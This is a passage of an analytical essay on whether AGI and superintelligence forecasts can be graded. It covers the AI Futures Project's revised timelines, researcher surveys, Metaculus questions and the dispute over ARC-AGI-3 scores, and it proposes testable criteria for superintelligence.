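One reason was that he now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. This revision easily passes Lakatos's test because a year of measurements could distinguish the two rates. Horizons would grow about 4.5-fold in a year at the old rate and eightfold at the new one.

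He also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this change brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the total revision. It may be correct, but it adds no prediction that anyone can check before an Automated Coder arrives, so a sceptic can reasonably treat it differently from the rest of the revision.

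By August the group had doubts about the whole approach. AI Futures Project called it unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers. A simple version of the second works like this. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would mean an Automated Coder had arrived. The speed-up would then be

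- 3 times in January 2027
- 5 times in June 2027
- 9 times in November 2027
- 17 times in April 2028

and it would reach 20 in May 2028. Changing the yardstick therefore brought new predictions, with several dates on which they could fail.

These forecasts will be hard to grade because people disagree even about how much AI speeds up work now. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considers too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 times in a survey. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder to May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027.

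The group found it somewhat encouraging that all three of its methods gave similar dates. It also disclosed that its members may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed what they already believed. They tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland had seen the simple model's output before choosing his numbers for the full one. Agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would be.

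The forecasters also differ greatly in how much they risk being proved wrong. In the AI Futures Project's August forecasts, Kokotajlo gave an 80% probability that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland gave the same probability to the period between June 2027 and October 2070. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would not arrive by the end of April 2030, and Lifland gave nearly 50%.

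The same update made a change that could weaken all these tests. The group said it had never been very clear about whether it was forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Its forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This is sensible to forecast, especially for officials deciding whether to slow AI down. But if 2027 ends without AI that can replace human researchers, and companies paused some of their work that year, the group could say its condition wasn't met. To rule this out, it would have to say beforehand how big a pause counts and also publish forecasts without the condition.

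The change also makes the August and April dates hard to compare. Some members had already been assuming no slowdown, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the move to earlier dates came from the new condition.

### Surveys and crowds

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues report that the median answer in the 2023 survey was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. In the next survey it was 2042. The median expected wait fell from 38 years in 2022 to 24 in 2023, which doesn't fit the joke that the date always stays the same distance away.

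Sarma and colleagues think the signal is stronger because several independent methods have moved towards earlier dates. That is reasonable, but a long run of moves in one direction is also a sign that people are updating too slowly. Anyone who expects the next survey to give an earlier date should already expect a date earlier than the last survey's. Two moves are too few to show that people are updating too slowly, and different people answer each time, so the median can move even if nobody changes their mind.

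Metaculus has two AGI questions, each requiring a single system to pass a fixed list of tests. In July 2026 its median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which must, among other things, control a robot well enough to assemble a model car. Sarma and colleagues say that in 2025 the medians on questions like these were five years away, or about 2030, down from fifty years away. The date for the harder question has apparently moved later since then, although "five years" is a round figure that covers both questions. Metaculus publishes the median without a shared set of reasons, so nobody can apply Lakatos's test to it.

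### How much the definition decides

The 2023 AI Impacts survey also asked when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for high-level machine intelligence.

AI Impacts told respondents in both questions to consider what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires companies to deploy the machines as well as build them, but under those instructions deployment shouldn't affect the answers. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Much of the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations must therefore come from how people react to those two words, which suggests that many respondents don't have a settled date in mind for either.

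The form of the question also affects the dates people give. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, and asks others for the chance that it happens by a given year. Someone with a clear probability curve would give matching answers to both. According to Sarma and colleagues, framing effects like these can move a date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Framing doesn't explain the shift of about that size between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, because AI Impacts used the same framings both times.

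In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), an article in Korean about whether such predictions can be graded, gives the panel's definition, which requires AI to outperform the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most of its members would agree by 2100 that AGI exists. Its chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40%, and without the assumption its even-odds date would be later than 2050.

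Even surveys that use the same term can define it differently. In an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, "high-level machine intelligence" meant a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That is a much easier target than doing every task better and more cheaply, so the move from that survey's date to 2047 or 2042 doesn't show whether researchers changed their minds. In the report relayed by HotNews.ro, Henry Papadatos, who runs the French non-profit SaferAI, says the term AGI made sense when AI systems could only play games such as chess and Go. Today's systems are already fairly general, so the term no longer distinguishes them from future ones.

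Some forecasters give no definition at all. Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* made nine predictions for the following twelve months, and the last was just "AGI 2027", which has no conditions to check. Lee points out that Benaich usually grades his own predictions strictly. He marked two of his previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and he checks every condition in a prediction, not just the easiest one.

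### GPT-6 Astra and the goalposts

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules players must work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. On 3 September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games) and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context.

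OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test. The technology site The Next Web replied in a headline that the 99.9% score came from "a harness, not the model", and the foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. On this view, OpenAI changed the standard by choosing a set-up that gave a higher score. But buyers of an AI system also get the harness, the software around the model, so OpenAI can argue that 99.9% is the better measure of what its product can do.

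The foundation also said it wasn't claiming Astra was AGI, and Marcus disputed that it was. Enthusiasts can accuse them of changing their criteria too, because sceptics had cited tests like this one as evidence of what AI lacked, and six months later a near-perfect score apparently wasn't enough.

What each side said beforehand is the best guide to who is right. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, wrote in December 2024, when another OpenAI model did well on the first version, that passing it would not amount to AGI. He said AGI would have arrived when nobody could design tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. His position in September 2026 was therefore consistent with what he had said earlier. But a sceptic who cited the 0.5% in March as proof that language models can't handle unfamiliar problems should concede that this proof no longer holds. The same goes for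 enthusiasts who ignored the 0.5% and then celebrated the 99.9%.

### Writing the criteria for superintelligence

Defining the terms of a vague prediction can make it testable. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, the author credits Anthropic for making a prediction but wishes it had been more precise and had said what to expect along the way. The article then defines powerful AI clearly enough to judge whether the prediction comes true, and gives it about a 6% chance.

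Superintelligence needs the same treatment. Here is a first attempt:

*By 31 December 2040, one AI system will outperform the best human teams in at least 45 of 50 fields. An independent panel will draw the fields by lot from a list that exists today, and will write the tasks after the developer has finished the system.*

Drawing lots and writing the tasks late would stop a developer from training the system for the test. But this version doesn't specify whether "one AI system" includes a harness, or a thousand copies working together, so the Astra argument could start again. It also sets no limit on cost, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute allows up to five times the human cost. A system that needed a billion dollars to beat a team of chemists would matter much less than one that needed a thousand dollars.

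A narrow win in 45 fields would not be superintelligence either, because the definition says "far exceeds". The criteria have to turn that into a number, for example by requiring the system to do in a week what the best team can't do in a year. Chalmers would object that this rewards speed, which he doesn't count as greater intelligence. He might prefer a test using problems that the best people have tried and failed to solve for decades. Whoever writes the criteria has to choose one, and forecasts for the two versions could be years apart.

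Judges would also have to recognize work that is better than anything they could do. This is easiest where an answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can verify or a drug that works in a trial. It is much harder for a legal argument or a plan to reform a country's schools. METR's experience suggests that AI does worse at work that calls for judgement. If the criteria covered only checkable work, an AI system might therefore meet them years before it far exceeded people at nearly every kind of thinking.

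The criteria also need to define the date of arrival. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when people use it widely, and when it transforms society. A company might keep a superintelligent system to itself for months. The criteria could use the day the system first existed or the day the panel confirmed the result, but the first option would require access to the company's records.

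Somebody also has to run the tests. Metaculus's easier AGI question requires a system that could win a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a conversation contest that nobody has held since 2019. Some of the delay its forecasters expect may be the time it takes someone to arrange a test. Criteria for superintelligence should name the judging panel and its funding, and specify what happens if the panel can't decide by the deadline. They should also specify whether a war or an agreed pause cancels the question or counts as a "no".

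Forecasters will probably come to regret part of whatever definition they choose, since people in 2040 will know much more about intelligence than people do now. They can publish a better question when that happens, as long as they leave the old one open and keep forecasting it. Readers could then see how much of the change in the forecast date came from new evidence and how much from the new definition.
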